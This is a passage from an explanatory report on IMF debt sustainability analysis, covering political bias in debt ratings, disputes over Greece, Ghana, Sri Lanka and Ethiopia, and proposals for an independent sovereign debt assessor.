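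The IMF's interests had changed as well. It had already lent its money, a new government was asking for relief, and a larger cut to bondholders' claims would make the IMF's own loan safer. Bondholders therefore had some reason to discount the pessimistic verdict of 2020, and critics of the programme had reason to discount the optimistic verdicts of 2018. A verdict is most convincing when it goes against the assessor's interests, and none of these clearly did so at the time.

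### The analysis as protection

Henning argues that debt sustainability analysis helps protect the IMF from pressure to lend to countries that can't repay. Creditors push for these loans because the money helps repay them, and debtor governments push for them because their finance ministers may lose their jobs if the money doesn't arrive. With a lending rule and a published method, staff can answer that the country's figures don't meet the rule, instead of having to refuse powerful members on their own authority.

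Argentina's case provides some support for this. The government wanted the largest package it could get from the IMF, and many staff members said in interviews that the policy had held the amount down. The policy also led the IMF to spell out the programme's risks, above all that Argentina might change course after the 2019 election. Still, de Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía conclude that the policy failed to meet three of its four objectives, including protecting the IMF's resources. They add that the favourable assessments may have made the loan look less risky than it was.

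The loans the IMF approved can't show how well the rule works. Suppose ten governments want loans they won't be able to repay. If the rule stops eight of them and staff bend the forecast for the other two, outsiders will see two bad forecasts and probably never hear of the eight refusals. Some governments won't ask, because they expect to be turned down.

Henning reports a concern that the protection has weakened over time. He also notes that analysts disputed many findings when they were made, sometimes from inside the institutions, which answers the objection that critics rely only on hindsight.

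The IMF has also shown that it can lend without a favourable forecast. In January 2003 staff weren't convinced by a programme for Argentina, but management recommended it anyway, and the board approved it for reasons that went beyond the technical ones. Several staff interviewed about Argentina's 2018 programme thought the IMF could have done the same then. Shareholders would have had to take responsibility for a political decision, and staff could have said what they thought of the debt.

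### Do allies get better ratings?

Argentina might be an exception, since few borrowers are so large or have such powerful support. Lang and Presbitero (2018), in *Room for discretion?*, looked for a general pattern in the framework for low-income countries. They had internal data on every analysis from December 2006 to January 2015 (377, by a later paper's count), so they could compare the rating that the mechanical rules implied in each case with the one the IMF and World Bank gave.

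Lang and Presbitero found that countries politically aligned with the institutions' major shareholders were more likely to have their rating improved, especially in election years and when the rules alone didn't give a clear-cut result. They also found that the institutions' bureaucratic incentives affected the decision to override the rules.

The design is good because it isolates staff judgment. A country with healthy exports will get a good mechanical rating, so its exports can't easily explain why staff improved the rating further. But staff are supposed to consider what the model leaves out, which may include powerful allies. An ally of the United States can perhaps expect emergency aid in a crisis, which would make its debt safer than the mechanical rating indicates.

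Alignment has more influence in borderline cases, which fits both explanations. Staff could most easily do an ally a favour in those cases, and any useful extra information they had would also matter most there. The stronger effect in election years is harder to explain by extra information, since elections don't usually improve a government's finances.

Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim (2025), in their working paper *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis*, studied the same question using 1,013 analyses of 78 low-income countries between 2005 and 2024. They measured alignment by how closely a country votes with the United States or China in the United Nations General Assembly, and by how much aid it receives from each. After allowing for growth, external debt, currency reserves and other economic conditions, they found that countries close to the United States received better ratings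 and countries close to China received worse ones.

Their estimates imply that doubling American aid to a country lowers its odds of a worse rating by about 15%, while doubling Chinese aid raises them by only 3% or 4%. The results based on voting are larger, but those for the United States and China may be largely the same finding, because the voting measure places countries on a single scale, on which a poor country far from the United States is usually close to China.

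They also used a language model trained on financial texts to classify the tone of each report's summary. Countries with closer ties to the United States received more positive summaries, while ties to China made no clear difference. In a second check, they found 78 reports that sounded positive despite a rating of moderate risk or worse. Countries that received more American aid were more likely to get such a report.

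Cheng and colleagues' evidence covers more years than Lang and Presbitero's but is weaker, because they compare countries with similar economies instead of comparing each country's final rating with its mechanical one. A difference they haven't measured, such as how well a government manages its budget, could both attract American aid and earn a better rating. They describe their results as preliminary and were still adding about a hundred analyses to the data.

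### Influence or forecasting error?

A forecast can be badly wrong even if nobody pressured the forecaster. Cheng and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Gaudin and others, which examined 605 analyses and found too much optimism about larger economies, mostly because staff had underestimated those countries' budget deficits. Staff may be bad at predicting deficits. They may also be reluctant to tell any government that its budget plan will fail, which would be a bias but not favouritism towards allies.

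If there is favouritism, forecasts for allies should turn out too optimistic more often than forecasts for other countries. Checking forecasts against outcomes is a better test than comparing ratings, because allies may really be safer, in which case their better forecasts should come true.

Cheng and colleagues ran this test and got their weakest results. They made twelve estimates of the link between alignment and errors in growth forecasts, using two measures of alignment with each power and three ways of calculating the error. Only one estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. It showed that countries with more Chinese lending received more optimistic growth forecasts, contrary to their hypothesis. For forecasts of external debt, only three of twelve estimates were significant even at the loosest conventional threshold. The clearest pattern was that staff were more likely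 to underestimate future debt for countries that voted differently from China.

They also asked whether the bias changed with voting power. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to raise China's share of the votes by 2.3 percentage points and reduce the American share slightly. Before then, countries that voted differently from China had received more optimistic growth forecasts, and afterwards the difference almost disappeared. But the new voting shares didn't take effect until January 2016, which makes this weaker evidence that shareholders' votes matter. Staff may have responded to China's growing importance before it had the votes, or something else may have changed around 2010.

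In the same tables, growth forecasts were no more optimistic for countries in an IMF programme than for others. By one of the three methods, debt forecasts for programme countries were more pessimistic. So the IMF's stake as a lender doesn't seem to have made its forecasts more optimistic, at least in low-income countries, though its shareholders' alliances may have.

That finding can't be extended to loans as large as Argentina's, which are governed by a different framework. The Independent Evaluation Office's background paper counts only three cases under the current rules for exceptional access, too few for any statistical test. For such loans, the best evidence of influence is a record of how staff arrived at their assumptions. In Argentina's case, the background paper that supplies much of that record appeared more than five years after the programme collapsed.

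## What happens when assessors use different criteria?

Even if nobody had put pressure on IMF staff over Argentina, another economist could have studied the same accounts and honestly reached a different verdict. Before calculating anything, debt assessors have to decide what to count, how to measure it, what to assume about the future and what threshold to apply. Readers may suspect bias in conflicting verdicts when the assessors have only made different choices.

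### How two honest assessors reach opposite verdicts

Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 billion. Its government owes $60 billion, including $20 billion of low-interest official loans with a present value of only $10 billion. A state-owned electricity company owes another $8 billion. One assessor counts only the government's own debt, at present value, which comes to 50% of GDP. She sets the limit at 55% and expects growth of 3%, which would keep the debt ratio steady, so she calls the debt sustainable. A colleague could reach the opposite verdict by changing any one of these choices. Counting the loans at face value would raise the ratio to 60%, and including the electricity company's debt would raise it to 58%. Slower growth would make the ratio climb over time, and a limit of, say, 45% would already be exceeded.

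| Choice | First assessor | Colleague | Colleague's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to count | Government debt | Government and company debt | 58% |
| How to measure it | Present value | Face value | 60% |
| What to assume | 3% growth | 2% growth | 55.1% after ten years |
| Where the limit lies | 55% | 35% | 50%, over the limit |

The electricity company's debt belongs in the total if the government would have to rescue the company. According to Henning, Chinese officials argue that restructurings include too much debt from state companies, including loans that viable ones took out without a government guarantee. The argument may be right, but it also suits China's interests, because China is a major creditor and a lender takes no loss on debts that stay outside a restructuring.

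Events will eventually show which assessor forecast growth better, though perhaps not for ten years. But whether 55% was the right limit depends on how many false alarms one would accept to avoid a missed crisis, so no event can settle that question.

### Greece, 2015–2018

From 2015 the IMF and the European institutions argued over whether Greece needed more debt relief. Greece owed about €326 billion, or 180% of GDP, more than two-thirds of it to other euro-area governments, their rescue funds and the European Central Bank.

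They did agree on how to measure the burden. The debt-to-GDP ratio was a poor guide, because the European loans had very low interest rates and an average maturity of around 40 years. Schumacher and Weder di Mauro (2016) estimated that, in present-value terms, 37% of Greece's debt was in effect a grant. On that basis, a debt of 180% of GDP is about as heavy a burden as one of 113% on ordinary terms.

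The IMF therefore proposed looking at gross financing needs, the amount a government has to borrow in a year after using its primary surplus and other income to meet payments on its debt. In May 2016 the Eurogroup, the euro area's finance ministers, adopted a benchmark that Greece's needs should stay below 15% of GDP in the medium term and below 20% after that. If payments of 18% of GDP fall due in a year, a government with a primary surplus of 3.5% has to borrow 14.5%, which is within the 15% limit. With a surplus of 1.5%, it has to borrow 16.5% and exceeds the limit.

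Using a common benchmark didn't settle whether Greece needed more debt relief. Zettelmeyer, Kreplin and Panizza (2017), in *Does Greece Need More Official Debt Relief?*, set out the assumptions behind three positions. Creditor-country officials, such as Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, held one of these, that Greece needed reform and no further relief.

| | European institutions | IMF | Schäuble's position |
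|---|---|---|---|
| Primary surplus, % of GDP | 3.5% for ten years, falling to 1.5% by 2040 | 1.5% | 3.5% until 2033 |
| Long-run growth | 1.25% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long-run inflation | 2% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Income from privatisation | €17.4 billion | €2.9 billion | €28.5 billion |
| Result | Borderline | Unsustainable | Sustainable |

The IMF, the European institutions and Schäuble each reasoned correctly from their own assumptions. Zettelmeyer and colleagues ran each set of assumptions through the same model, with random shocks to growth, inflation and interest rates. On the IMF's assumptions, debt had a more than 80% chance of growing out of control. On the European institutions' assumptions, yearly financing needs had almost a 50% chance of rising above 20% of GDP, and on Schäuble's the chance was about 40%.

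The surplus mattered most. If interest and growth would otherwise keep debt constant relative to GDP, the European institutions' surpluses reduce it by about 32% of GDP more than the IMF's by 2040. In the IMF's *Greece* (2016), staff wouldn't assume a 3.5% surplus because Greece would have needed a further budget improvement of 4.5% of GDP, and they saw little political support for taxing more people or cutting wages and pensions. They added that few countries had kept up such surpluses for a decade or more.

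Assessors also read the historical record differently. Bruegel's *Is Greek public debt unsustainable?* pointed out that Belgium had averaged a surplus of 4.3% from 1987 to 2008 and Italy 3.1% from 1992 to 2008. It saw no fundamental problem with a target of 3.5%, though it objected to the timing. Zettelmeyer and colleagues looked at 48 countries and put the chance of averaging at least 3.5% for 16 years at only 4%. But Greece's debt was unusually high, and governments with high debts tend to run larger surpluses. Allowing for that raised the estimate to 20%, with a margin of error from zero to 60%. Their forecasts also suggested that the IMF was too gloomy, since they gave Greece about an 80% chance of a surplus above 1.5% by 2021.

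They concluded that Greece needed more relief. Zettelmeyer had been a senior official in Germany's economics ministry until 2016, and Kreplin still worked there, so neither had an obvious reason to favour a conclusion that would cost Germany money. The main parties' forecasts fitted their own interests better. European governments would have had to pay for the relief, while the IMF wanted every official creditor except itself to provide it.

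The dispute ended in a compromise that left the two sides' disagreement about the distant future unresolved. In June 2018 the euro-area governments postponed payments on a large part of their loans by ten years. The IMF had made debt relief a condition of joining the latest lending programme and never paid any money into it. It accepted that the deal had made the debt sustainable over the medium term but, according to Greek Reporter, still expected the debt ratio to start rising again around 2038.

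Greece has since done much better than the IMF expected. In 2016, IMF staff forecast that without relief, Greek debt would still be just under 160% of GDP in 2030. Debt peaked at 209.4% during the pandemic in 2020, then fell to 146.1% in 2025. In autumn 2026, the European Commission forecast a ratio of 135.7% for that year, below Italy's, as reported in newmoney's *Κομισιόν* (2026). The Commission puts the primary surplus at 5.1% of GDP in 2025 and 4.1% in 2026, so even the assumed 3.5% was too cautious for these years.

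This supports the European side on the surplus, but it doesn't show that Greece could have managed without relief, because Greece got relief. Inflation also helped by raising nominal GDP. Both sides had assumed long-run inflation of 2% or less, but the Commission expects 4.1% in 2026. The IMF's warning was mostly about the decades after 2030, when Greece has to replace cheap official loans with market borrowing. Greece has started to reduce that problem by repaying early. According to Proto Thema's *Μειώνεται ταχύτερα από τις προβλέψεις το Δημόσιο Χρέος* (2026), Greece paid off €6.94 billion of its first bailout loans in June 2026, years ahead of schedule.

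### Ghana and Sri Lanka

A single institution can also apply different criteria to similar countries. Ghana and Sri Lanka both defaulted in 2022 and then restructured their debts on the basis of IMF analyses. The target for public debt was 55% of GDP for Ghana and 110% for Sri Lanka.

The two countries fell under different frameworks. Ghana counted as a low-income country with medium debt-carrying capacity, so the 55% limit applied. Sri Lanka came under the IMF's framework for countries that can borrow on financial markets, which has no table of such limits and focuses on total public debt. The economist Brad Setser, whose criticism Henning quotes, thinks Sri Lanka could not carry twice as much. It collects little tax, exports little and had scarce foreign currency reserves. He warned that the IMF's targets left it highly exposed to another crisis.

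Part of the gap between 55% and 110% comes from the units. The low-income framework uses present value and the market-access framework uses face value, so a country with cheap loans can owe more than 55% of GDP and still meet a 55% target. But the two figures would be equivalent only if half the face value of Ghana's debt were in effect a grant, and even for Greece, with its forty-year loans, that share was only 37%.

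The choice of framework was partly discretionary. The World Bank classes countries as low-income by national income per head, but staff have some leeway near the boundary. Henning mentions Ghana as a country they can keep in the low-income group because it is vulnerable to debt distress. He reports that under the other framework, Ghana's creditors might have had to give only about half as much relief. The choice of framework, which staff made before the analysis began, may therefore have mattered more to creditors than any forecast in the analysis.

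Henning wants to remove this jump at the boundary, but economists disagree about which debt a unified method should count. Indermit Gill and Brian Pinto would assess all public debt together, because low-income governments increasingly borrow at home and at market rates, and a budget deficit adds to debt wherever the government borrows the money. Setser would keep a separate test for external debt, since paying foreigners uses up a country's foreign currency. Sri Lanka defaulted because it had run out. World Bank economists tested a very large number of models on past crises and found that adding domestic debt to models based on external debt did little to improve their predictions. This result favours Setser for now, though the economists expect it could change as domestic debt grows.

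Sri Lanka's bondholders had the opposite complaint to Setser's. They thought the IMF's forecasts of GDP and the exchange rate were too pessimistic, so they were being asked to give up too much. IMF staff wouldn't change the forecasts, so the bondholders and the government agreed on bonds whose payments depend on how the economy performs, with higher payments if the bondholders' forecast turns out to be right.

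Such a bond lets two parties sign a deal without agreeing about the future. It wouldn't have helped with Setser's objection, because he and the IMF differed over how much debt a given economy can bear. It also reduces the relief a country keeps if things go well, which may be why Ghana's government resisted a similar proposal from its bondholders.

### Ethiopia

In December 2023, Ethiopia stopped paying interest on its only international bond, worth $1 billion. The IMF judged the country's debt unsustainable, largely because its debt payments were too high relative to its exports. The bondholders argued that Ethiopia was temporarily short of foreign currency, not insolvent, and that the IMF had underestimated its exports. If they were right, the country needed more time to pay but no cut in what it owed.

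The bondholders could point to other countries. Henning cites a study by Pijus Virketis which found that IMF forecasts for countries in restructuring were far too pessimistic, whereas its forecasts for low-income countries are usually too optimistic. The Rio Times' *Moody's May Upgrade Ethiopia After Bond Swap* (2026) also reports that Ethiopia's foreign currency reserves rose from as little as $0.4 billion in September 2023 to about $7 billion in July 2026. That fits the bondholders' account, but a country that has stopped paying some of its creditors and is receiving IMF loans will build up reserves even if its debt is too high.

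Ethiopia also had to satisfy its official creditors, a committee of governments led by France and China. They insist on "comparability of treatment", meaning private creditors must accept losses comparable to the governments' own. In January 2026 Ethiopia reached a deal with the bondholders, but the official creditors rejected it as too generous. In May the bondholders turned down Ethiopia's revised offer.

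Creditors who want to share losses fairly can still disagree about whether their losses are comparable, because they discount future payments at different rates. Official creditors use 5% a year, while private investors say their cost of capital is more than 10%. Suppose a bondholder exchanges a $100 claim for a new $88 bond that pays 6.15% interest and repays the principal in three years. The new bond is worth about $91 at a 5% discount rate, a loss of 9%, but only about $80 at 10%, a loss of 20%. Bondholders can therefore feel that they have given up twice as much as official creditors calculate.

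The example resembles the deal that Ethiopia and the bondholders' committee announced on 29 June. Holders would get $880 of new bonds for every $1,000 of old ones, repayable in instalments by July 2029, along with most of the missed interest. They would also get a warrant, the right to buy into a future Ethiopian bond of up to $1 billion on terms fixed in advance. Ethiopia can instead pay up to $90 million in cash. The principal would be cut by $120 million, so the warrant could return up to three-quarters of that loss.

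The official creditors accepted this version on 31 July, but CNBC Africa's *Creditors Back Ethiopia’s Plan to Restructure Eurobond Debt* (2026) reported their concern that the warrant could leave bondholders better off than the governments. They reserved the right to reassess comparability when holders use the warrants, and warned that they might adjust their own relief.

Ethiopia's government had to resolve the disagreement between two groups of creditors, although it controlled neither the IMF's forecast nor the discount rates. In May 2026, the G20 group of large economies published a template for future restructurings that would put other debtors in the same position. According to the Atlantic Council's *The promise and limits of the new G20 template for debt restructuring*, official creditors first set their terms using the IMF's analysis, and the debtor then can't offer private creditors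 better terms. Private creditors have no say in either step. If the debtor breaks the agreement, the official creditors can restore the original payments and add five percentage points of interest as a penalty.

Ethiopia opened the formal exchange on 25 November 2026. Bondholders had until 11 December to respond, and settlement was due on 18 December, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Targets Dec. 18 Settlement to End Nearly Three-Year Eurobond Default* (2026). The exchange would bind all bondholders if holders of 75% of the principal agreed. The committee that negotiated the deal represented only about 45%, so the outcome was still open in early December.

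### Able to pay, or able to pay and develop?

All these disputes were about whether, and on what terms, a country could pay. Some critics think that question is too narrow, because a government can often keep paying its creditors by not building clinics or flood defences. Hirschel-Burns argues in *This Decade's Best Chance to Get Debt Sustainability Right* that the low-income framework can recommend a path that amounts to failure on development and climate. He reports that 47 of the 66 countries it covers would breach the framework's solvency thresholds within five years if they made the investments needed for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the Paris climate agreement. Some legal scholars go further and argue that a government's treaty commitments on climate and social conditions should have equal standing with its debts.

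*Debt Sustainability Assessments & Their Role in the Global Financial Architecture* (Stiglitz, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of the IMF's own definition of debt sustainability that requires solvency and also requires the debt to leave room for satisfactory growth. Critics can reasonably say they want the IMF to take the growth requirement seriously.

The best argument for the narrower meaning appears in Matthew Martin's chapter of the same volume, although he supports including the development goals. He concedes that counting all the spending they require would make debt unsustainable in virtually every country. Lenders can't use a verdict that is nearly always the same to predict which countries will default. It could also hurt the countries it is meant to help by delaying their IMF loans. Martin would let each country choose which goals to include, but then the verdict would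 depend partly on how ambitious its government is.

Some of this dispute is about forecasting. Suppose a country has debt of 45% of GDP and a limit of 55%. It borrows an extra 2% of GDP every year for ten years to build roads and irrigation. If interest and growth otherwise cancel out, its debt reaches 65% of GDP. But if the investments have made the economy a fifth larger by then than it would have been without them, the ratio is only 54%. Chinese officials and UN Trade and Development both argue that many countries' debts would look sustainable over a longer horizon, which gives investments time to pay off. They may be right about good projects, but a longer horizon also makes bad ones easier to justify, because nobody can check the forecast for twenty years.

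Even a lender who cares only about being repaid needs to forecast climate damage, including how likely a cyclone is. Eleven tropical cyclones hit Sri Lanka between 2000 and 2020, but its officials didn't want to complicate difficult debt negotiations by bringing in climate risk. In November 2025 Cyclone Ditwah became the country's deadliest natural disaster in more than twenty years. The IMF had to adjust its programme, and people called for the debt restructuring to be reopened.

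After the forecasts are made, someone still has to make a value judgment about how much a population should go without so that its government can pay. It seems better to keep that judgment visible than to build it into a single verdict. Hirschel-Burns suggests something close to this for countries whose needs exceed what they can borrow. The IMF would publish alternative scenarios showing what mix of debt relief, taxes, grants and loans would let them invest while keeping their debt sustainable. Creditors could still see whether a country can pay, along with what its people would have to go without if it did.

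### Rating companies on sustainability

Investors use sustainability ratings to judge how a company handles environmental and social issues and how well it is governed. The agencies that produce these ratings often disagree, and there is no later outcome to check them against, as there is for a debt forecast when the country pays or defaults.

Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between two agencies' ratings, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. To find out why, they sorted the agencies' hundreds of indicators into common categories and worked out how each agency combined its category scores into a rating. They could then split the disagreement into three parts:

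- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies both judge how a company treats its workers, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits.
- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency includes political lobbying and another leaves it out.
- Weights accounted for 6%. Both include lobbying and labour practices, but they differ on which matters more.

Most of the disagreement comes from agencies measuring the same thing differently, and surprisingly little comes from how they weigh issues such as pollution and working conditions against each other. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others, which suggests that analysts' general impression of a company colours their judgment of the details. Even an agency completely independent of the companies it rates could have this problem.

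The European Union's rules for these agencies, which began to apply in July 2026, cover both independence and openness. Agencies must be authorised by or registered with the EU's financial markets regulator, or qualify under the rules for foreign providers. The legal entity that issues the ratings generally can't also sell consulting to companies or investors. Agencies must publish their methods and say whether a rating measures risks to the company's finances, the company's effect on the world, or both. If they combine environmental, social and governance scores into one number, they must disclose the weights.

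The rules don't require agencies to use the same method. Two authorised agencies with no conflicts of interest can still rate the same oil company differently, one giving it a high rating because climate policy barely threatens its profits and the other a low rating because its products heat the planet. An investor can now find out that the agencies assessed different things, but she still has to decide which matters to her.

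## What would a debt assessor independent of creditors look like, and why is there none?

The EU now generally stops sustainability rating agencies from selling advice to the companies they rate. Sovereign debt has no comparable rule, since the IMF and the World Bank lend to the countries whose debts they assess. Guzman and Stiglitz (2016) argue in *A Soft Law Mechanism for Sovereign Debt Restructuring* that no creditor, and no institution that represents one side more than the other, should host an impartial restructuring process. They also report that more than half of the restructurings with private creditors since 1970 were followed within five years by another restructuring or a default. New borrowing or bad luck may explain some of these relapses, but their frequency suggests that the first round of relief was often too small.

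Proposals for a neutral body go back at least to December 1933, when most of Latin America was in default. Mexico's foreign minister, José Manuel Puig, asked a Pan-American conference to consider having public international institutions handle debt negotiations instead of bankers' committees. Some governments that might have benefited wouldn't support him because they feared that doing so would make foreign investors doubt their credit. *Foundations for a Multilateral Sovereign Debt Mechanism*, written for the United Nations University (Franczak, Passarelli and Khatoon, 2025), recounts the episode and surveys the proposals made since.

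### A banker's plan for Indonesia

Indonesia once got a debt settlement from a single outsider. When General Suharto took power in the mid-1960s, he inherited foreign debts of about $2 billion, and the largest creditor was the Soviet Union. Western governments postponed Indonesia's payments to them a year at a time, then asked Hermann Josef Abs, a German banker who had led Deutsche Bank, to study the debt and propose a lasting settlement.

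In 1969 Abs proposed that Indonesia repay the principal over thirty years without further interest and treat all its creditors equally. The Western creditors agreed to a settlement along these lines in April 1970, though they postponed the interest due under the old contracts instead of cancelling it. At the 5% discount rate that official creditors use today, $100 repaid in thirty equal yearly instalments is worth about $51. The creditors could therefore tell their parliaments that Indonesia would repay all the principal, while relieving Indonesia of about half its real burden.

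Judged by who appointed him, Abs wasn't independent, since the creditors chose him and his own country was one of them. But this probably made his verdict more persuasive to them, because a banker working for creditors could be expected to favour repayment, yet he recommended generous terms. Indonesia could trust him too because he had negotiated for West Germany as a debtor at the London conference of 1952–53 and won a large reduction. Equal treatment of creditors also assured Western governments that their concessions wouldn't simply free up money for Moscow.

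Politics also helped, since Western governments wanted Suharto's anti-communist government to survive. Abs had to persuade relatively few governments, whereas a country that has issued bonds may owe thousands of investors, some of whom will sue.

### Who would appoint, pay and inform a new assessor?

In 2001, the IMF's second-in-command, Anne Krueger, proposed a more formal plan called the sovereign debt restructuring mechanism. A debtor would start the process, and a large majority of creditors could approve terms that bound the rest. A dispute resolution forum would settle conflicts. The IMF's managing director and a panel would select the forum's members, according to Franczak and colleagues.

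The forum would have been more independent than the IMF's board. It would have verified creditors' claims, overseen their votes and ruled on disputes, but it wouldn't have assessed debt sustainability or had the authority to overturn the IMF's assessment. A bondholder who thought the IMF's forecast was too gloomy couldn't have gone to the forum for an impartial ruling on it.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, went further in *Sovereign Debt Workouts* (2015), proposing a Debt Workout Institution that would bring debtors and creditors together, provide mediators or arbitrators, and keep a public record of past restructurings. The debtor would start by assessing its own debt, then review the result with all its creditors at a first meeting. If they went on to negotiate, the debtor or the institution would suggest an impartial assessor, and the parties would have to agree on the choice.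 The assessor would report on the debt and recommend restructuring terms.

Requiring both sides' agreement makes it hard for either to choose a sympathetic assessor, but it also lets either side delay by rejecting every candidate. The 2015 plan would allow deadlines for each step to be set at the first meeting, though a deadline helps only if missing it has consequences. UNCTAD would also have the debtor pay any negotiating costs the institution's budget didn't cover, with help from donors if necessary. An assessor who wanted more work would then have to stay acceptable to both the creditors and the government paying the bill.

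In a 2025 brief that appeared in Creamer Media, debt campaigners call for a UN convention on sovereign debt. Under it, restructurings would rest on analyses independent of both the debtor and its creditors, and therefore done outside the IMF and World Bank. The campaigners don't say who would appoint or pay the analysts. These omissions are serious because a body financed mainly by rich governments, or appointed by a vote in which borrowing countries had a large majority, would again be suspected of bias.

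In 2023 UNCTAD proposed starting smaller, with a Global Debt Authority founded by a few willing governments. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose charter Franczak and colleagues trace to negotiations among 12 countries. The authority would advise, collect data and develop voluntary standards, in the hope that other countries would join once it proved useful.

| Proposal | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Where do the data come from? | Does the verdict bind? |
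|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum in the IMF's plan | IMF managing director and a panel | Presumably the IMF | Creditors' claims; the IMF keeps the debt forecast | Yes on disputes, subject to creditors' approval of a settlement |
| UNCTAD's Debt Workout Institution | Debtor or institution suggests; parties agree | Institution's budget, then the debtor, with donor help | Debtor's own analysis and verified claims | No, but an arbitrator's later award can |
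| Campaigners' UN process | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Yes for debt relief, no for new loans |
| UNCTAD's Global Debt Authority | Founding governments, using expert committees | Unspecified; it needs funding for a secretariat | A database it would build | Not at first |

Franczak and colleagues suggest a way to use the IMF or World Bank without fully trusting either, though they don't add a mechanism of their own. When governments set up a fund for climate damage, rich countries wanted the World Bank to host it and poorer ones objected. They compromised by making the Bank a temporary host under strict conditions, and the poorer countries could leave if it broke them. The IMF might host debt assessors on similar terms, but the threat to leave would only have force if the assessors had somewhere else to go, and no other host is ready.

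A debt assessor outside the IMF would not necessarily be free of creditors' influence. Hurley (2024), in *How Transparency Makes Debt Sustainability Analyses a Trusted and Effective Tool*, cites Puerto Rico, where a special oversight board handled the restructuring of more than $72 billion in debt from 2016. The IMF had no part in it, yet critics accused the board's US government appointees of favouring bondholders over residents.

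### Two assessors, one loan

Under the campaigners' plan, the IMF would still do its own analysis to decide whether to lend. The campaigners accept that nobody could force creditors to provide new money, and they expect creditors to keep asking for an IMF programme as a sign that a country is worth lending to. The IMF and the independent assessor would have to work closely together, because the size of the IMF's loan affects how much debt relief a country needs, and the relief affects how much the IMF can lend.

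The independent assessor and the IMF could still reach different verdicts. Suppose a country owes $16 billion. If the assessor finds that it can carry $13 billion but the IMF puts the limit at $11 billion, creditors might give up $3 billion and the IMF would still refuse to lend, because it would consider the remaining debt unsustainable. If the assessor puts the limit at $11 billion and the IMF at $13 billion, creditors would give up $5 billion and the IMF would not object. A country that needs the IMF's money would therefore get at least as much relief as the IMF considers necessary, and the independent verdict could only increase that amount.

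That makes the plan unattractive to bondholders who think the IMF is too pessimistic, as Ethiopia's and Sri Lanka's bondholders did. They would face a second assessor who could raise their losses but couldn't reduce them. The IMF could solve this by agreeing in advance to accept the assessor's verdict, but it would then be lending its members' money on someone else's judgment.

### The case for leaving it with the IMF

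Henning sees no prospect, outside the euro area, of agreement on giving the job to anyone but the IMF and World Bank. He argues that they have better access to information than other candidates, and expert staff with some autonomy. Nearly every country is a member, so their decisions represent a common position of debtors and creditors, even if many members dislike how the votes are distributed. They also have money to lend. Most governments, and private investors too, regard them as more objective than the other parties, although both institutions are themselves creditors.

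A new body could reproduce some of these advantages. It could hire economists, and a government that wanted debt relief could open its books to them. Senegal's hidden debts show that the IMF's access has limits too. The UN already has near-universal membership, as Henning acknowledges, but it can't offer a loan, so a finance minister who disagrees with the IMF still has to satisfy the IMF to get the money.

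The IMF's loans are therefore the best reason to leave the assessment with it, but they also give it a conflict of interest. Abs had no money to lend, but he didn't have to persuade the IMF to accept his figures, and Indonesia was already receiving IMF and Western support.

Governments have also voted on the question in general terms. In September 2014 the UN General Assembly decided by 124 votes to 11, with 41 abstentions, to work towards a legal framework for debt restructuring. A year later it adopted nine principles, including impartiality, by 136 votes to 6, again with 41 abstentions. The six votes against came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Israel and Japan. Guzman and Stiglitz point out that emerging economies issue most of their international bonds under American or British jurisdiction. An international tribunal could order a country's debt reduced,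 but if New York courts didn't recognise the order, a bondholder could still sue there for full payment.

The United States, which opposed Krueger's plan, could also block it. The plan required a change to the IMF's founding treaty, and such changes need 85% of the votes, which the other members can't reach without the United States. Private creditors also opposed the plan because they worried it would encourage governments to default, as did some emerging economies, which feared losing access to markets. A government that campaigns for an easier way to restructure debt may look as if it plans to use it, as Latin American governments had feared in 1933, so each debtor has an interest in leaving the campaigning to others.

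### Have parallel analyses changed anything?

Several institutions besides the IMF and World Bank assess debt. UNCTAD and the Asian, African and Inter-American development banks each have their own framework. China's finance ministry has published a template for countries in its Belt and Road lending programme. If these bodies can do the work, a new assessor wouldn't have to start from nothing. But Henning considers their analyses peripheral to decisions about lending and debt relief, except in the euro area.

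China tried to secure a formal role for a second opinion. When the G20 set up its Common Framework for restructuring poor countries' debts in 2020, Chinese officials got a phrase into the text saying that official creditors' "collective assessment" would help determine whether a country needed relief and how much. The creditors have never used this provision, and in every case so far only the IMF and World Bank's analysis has guided the relief.

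Argentina's analysis of its own debt in 2020 is harder to judge. The country reached a deal with its bondholders that year, but the IMF had helped with the analysis and had itself concluded that Argentina needed substantial relief. Because Argentina and the IMF agreed, the case doesn't show what would have happened if they hadn't.

Parties with money at stake had the clearest effects. European institutions had their own view of Greece's debt, and because they were its main lenders, they could finance the country without waiting for the IMF to agree. Sri Lanka's bondholders couldn't change the IMF's forecast, but they got their performance-linked bonds. In both cases, the creditors could withhold something the country needed. UNCTAD has no such leverage, so its neutrality hasn't given it much influence. A neutral assessor would probably need both sides to promise, before seeing its verdict,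 that they would use it.

### What governments agreed in Seville

Supporters of a new body had another chance at the fourth international conference on financing for development, held in Seville in the summer of 2025. The negotiators' draft from that March proposed a UN process among governments to close gaps in the handling of sovereign debt, and listed a "multilateral sovereign debt mechanism" as one option.

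Franczak and colleagues found strong support for a UN mechanism among African countries, small island states and the least developed countries. India took no clear side, and China didn't endorse the mechanism. The EU suggested an annual dialogue between the UN and official creditors instead. The United States rejected any UN role and left the negotiations on 17 June, the day the final draft appeared. By then the negotiators had removed the mechanism but kept the process.

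Governments adopted this text by consensus in Seville, without the United States. They also agreed to create a platform where borrowing countries could share experience. In October 2025, Spain and UNCTAD launched the Sevilla Forum on Debt for discussion among borrowers, lenders and experts. The platform and the forum may help debtors coordinate, as creditors have done for decades, but neither was set up to assess a country's debt.

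Decisions elsewhere have since reinforced the existing arrangement. The G20's restructuring template of May 2026 starts from the IMF's analysis, and the framework approved that September for low-income countries leaves the assessment to the IMF and World Bank.

### Opening up the existing analysis

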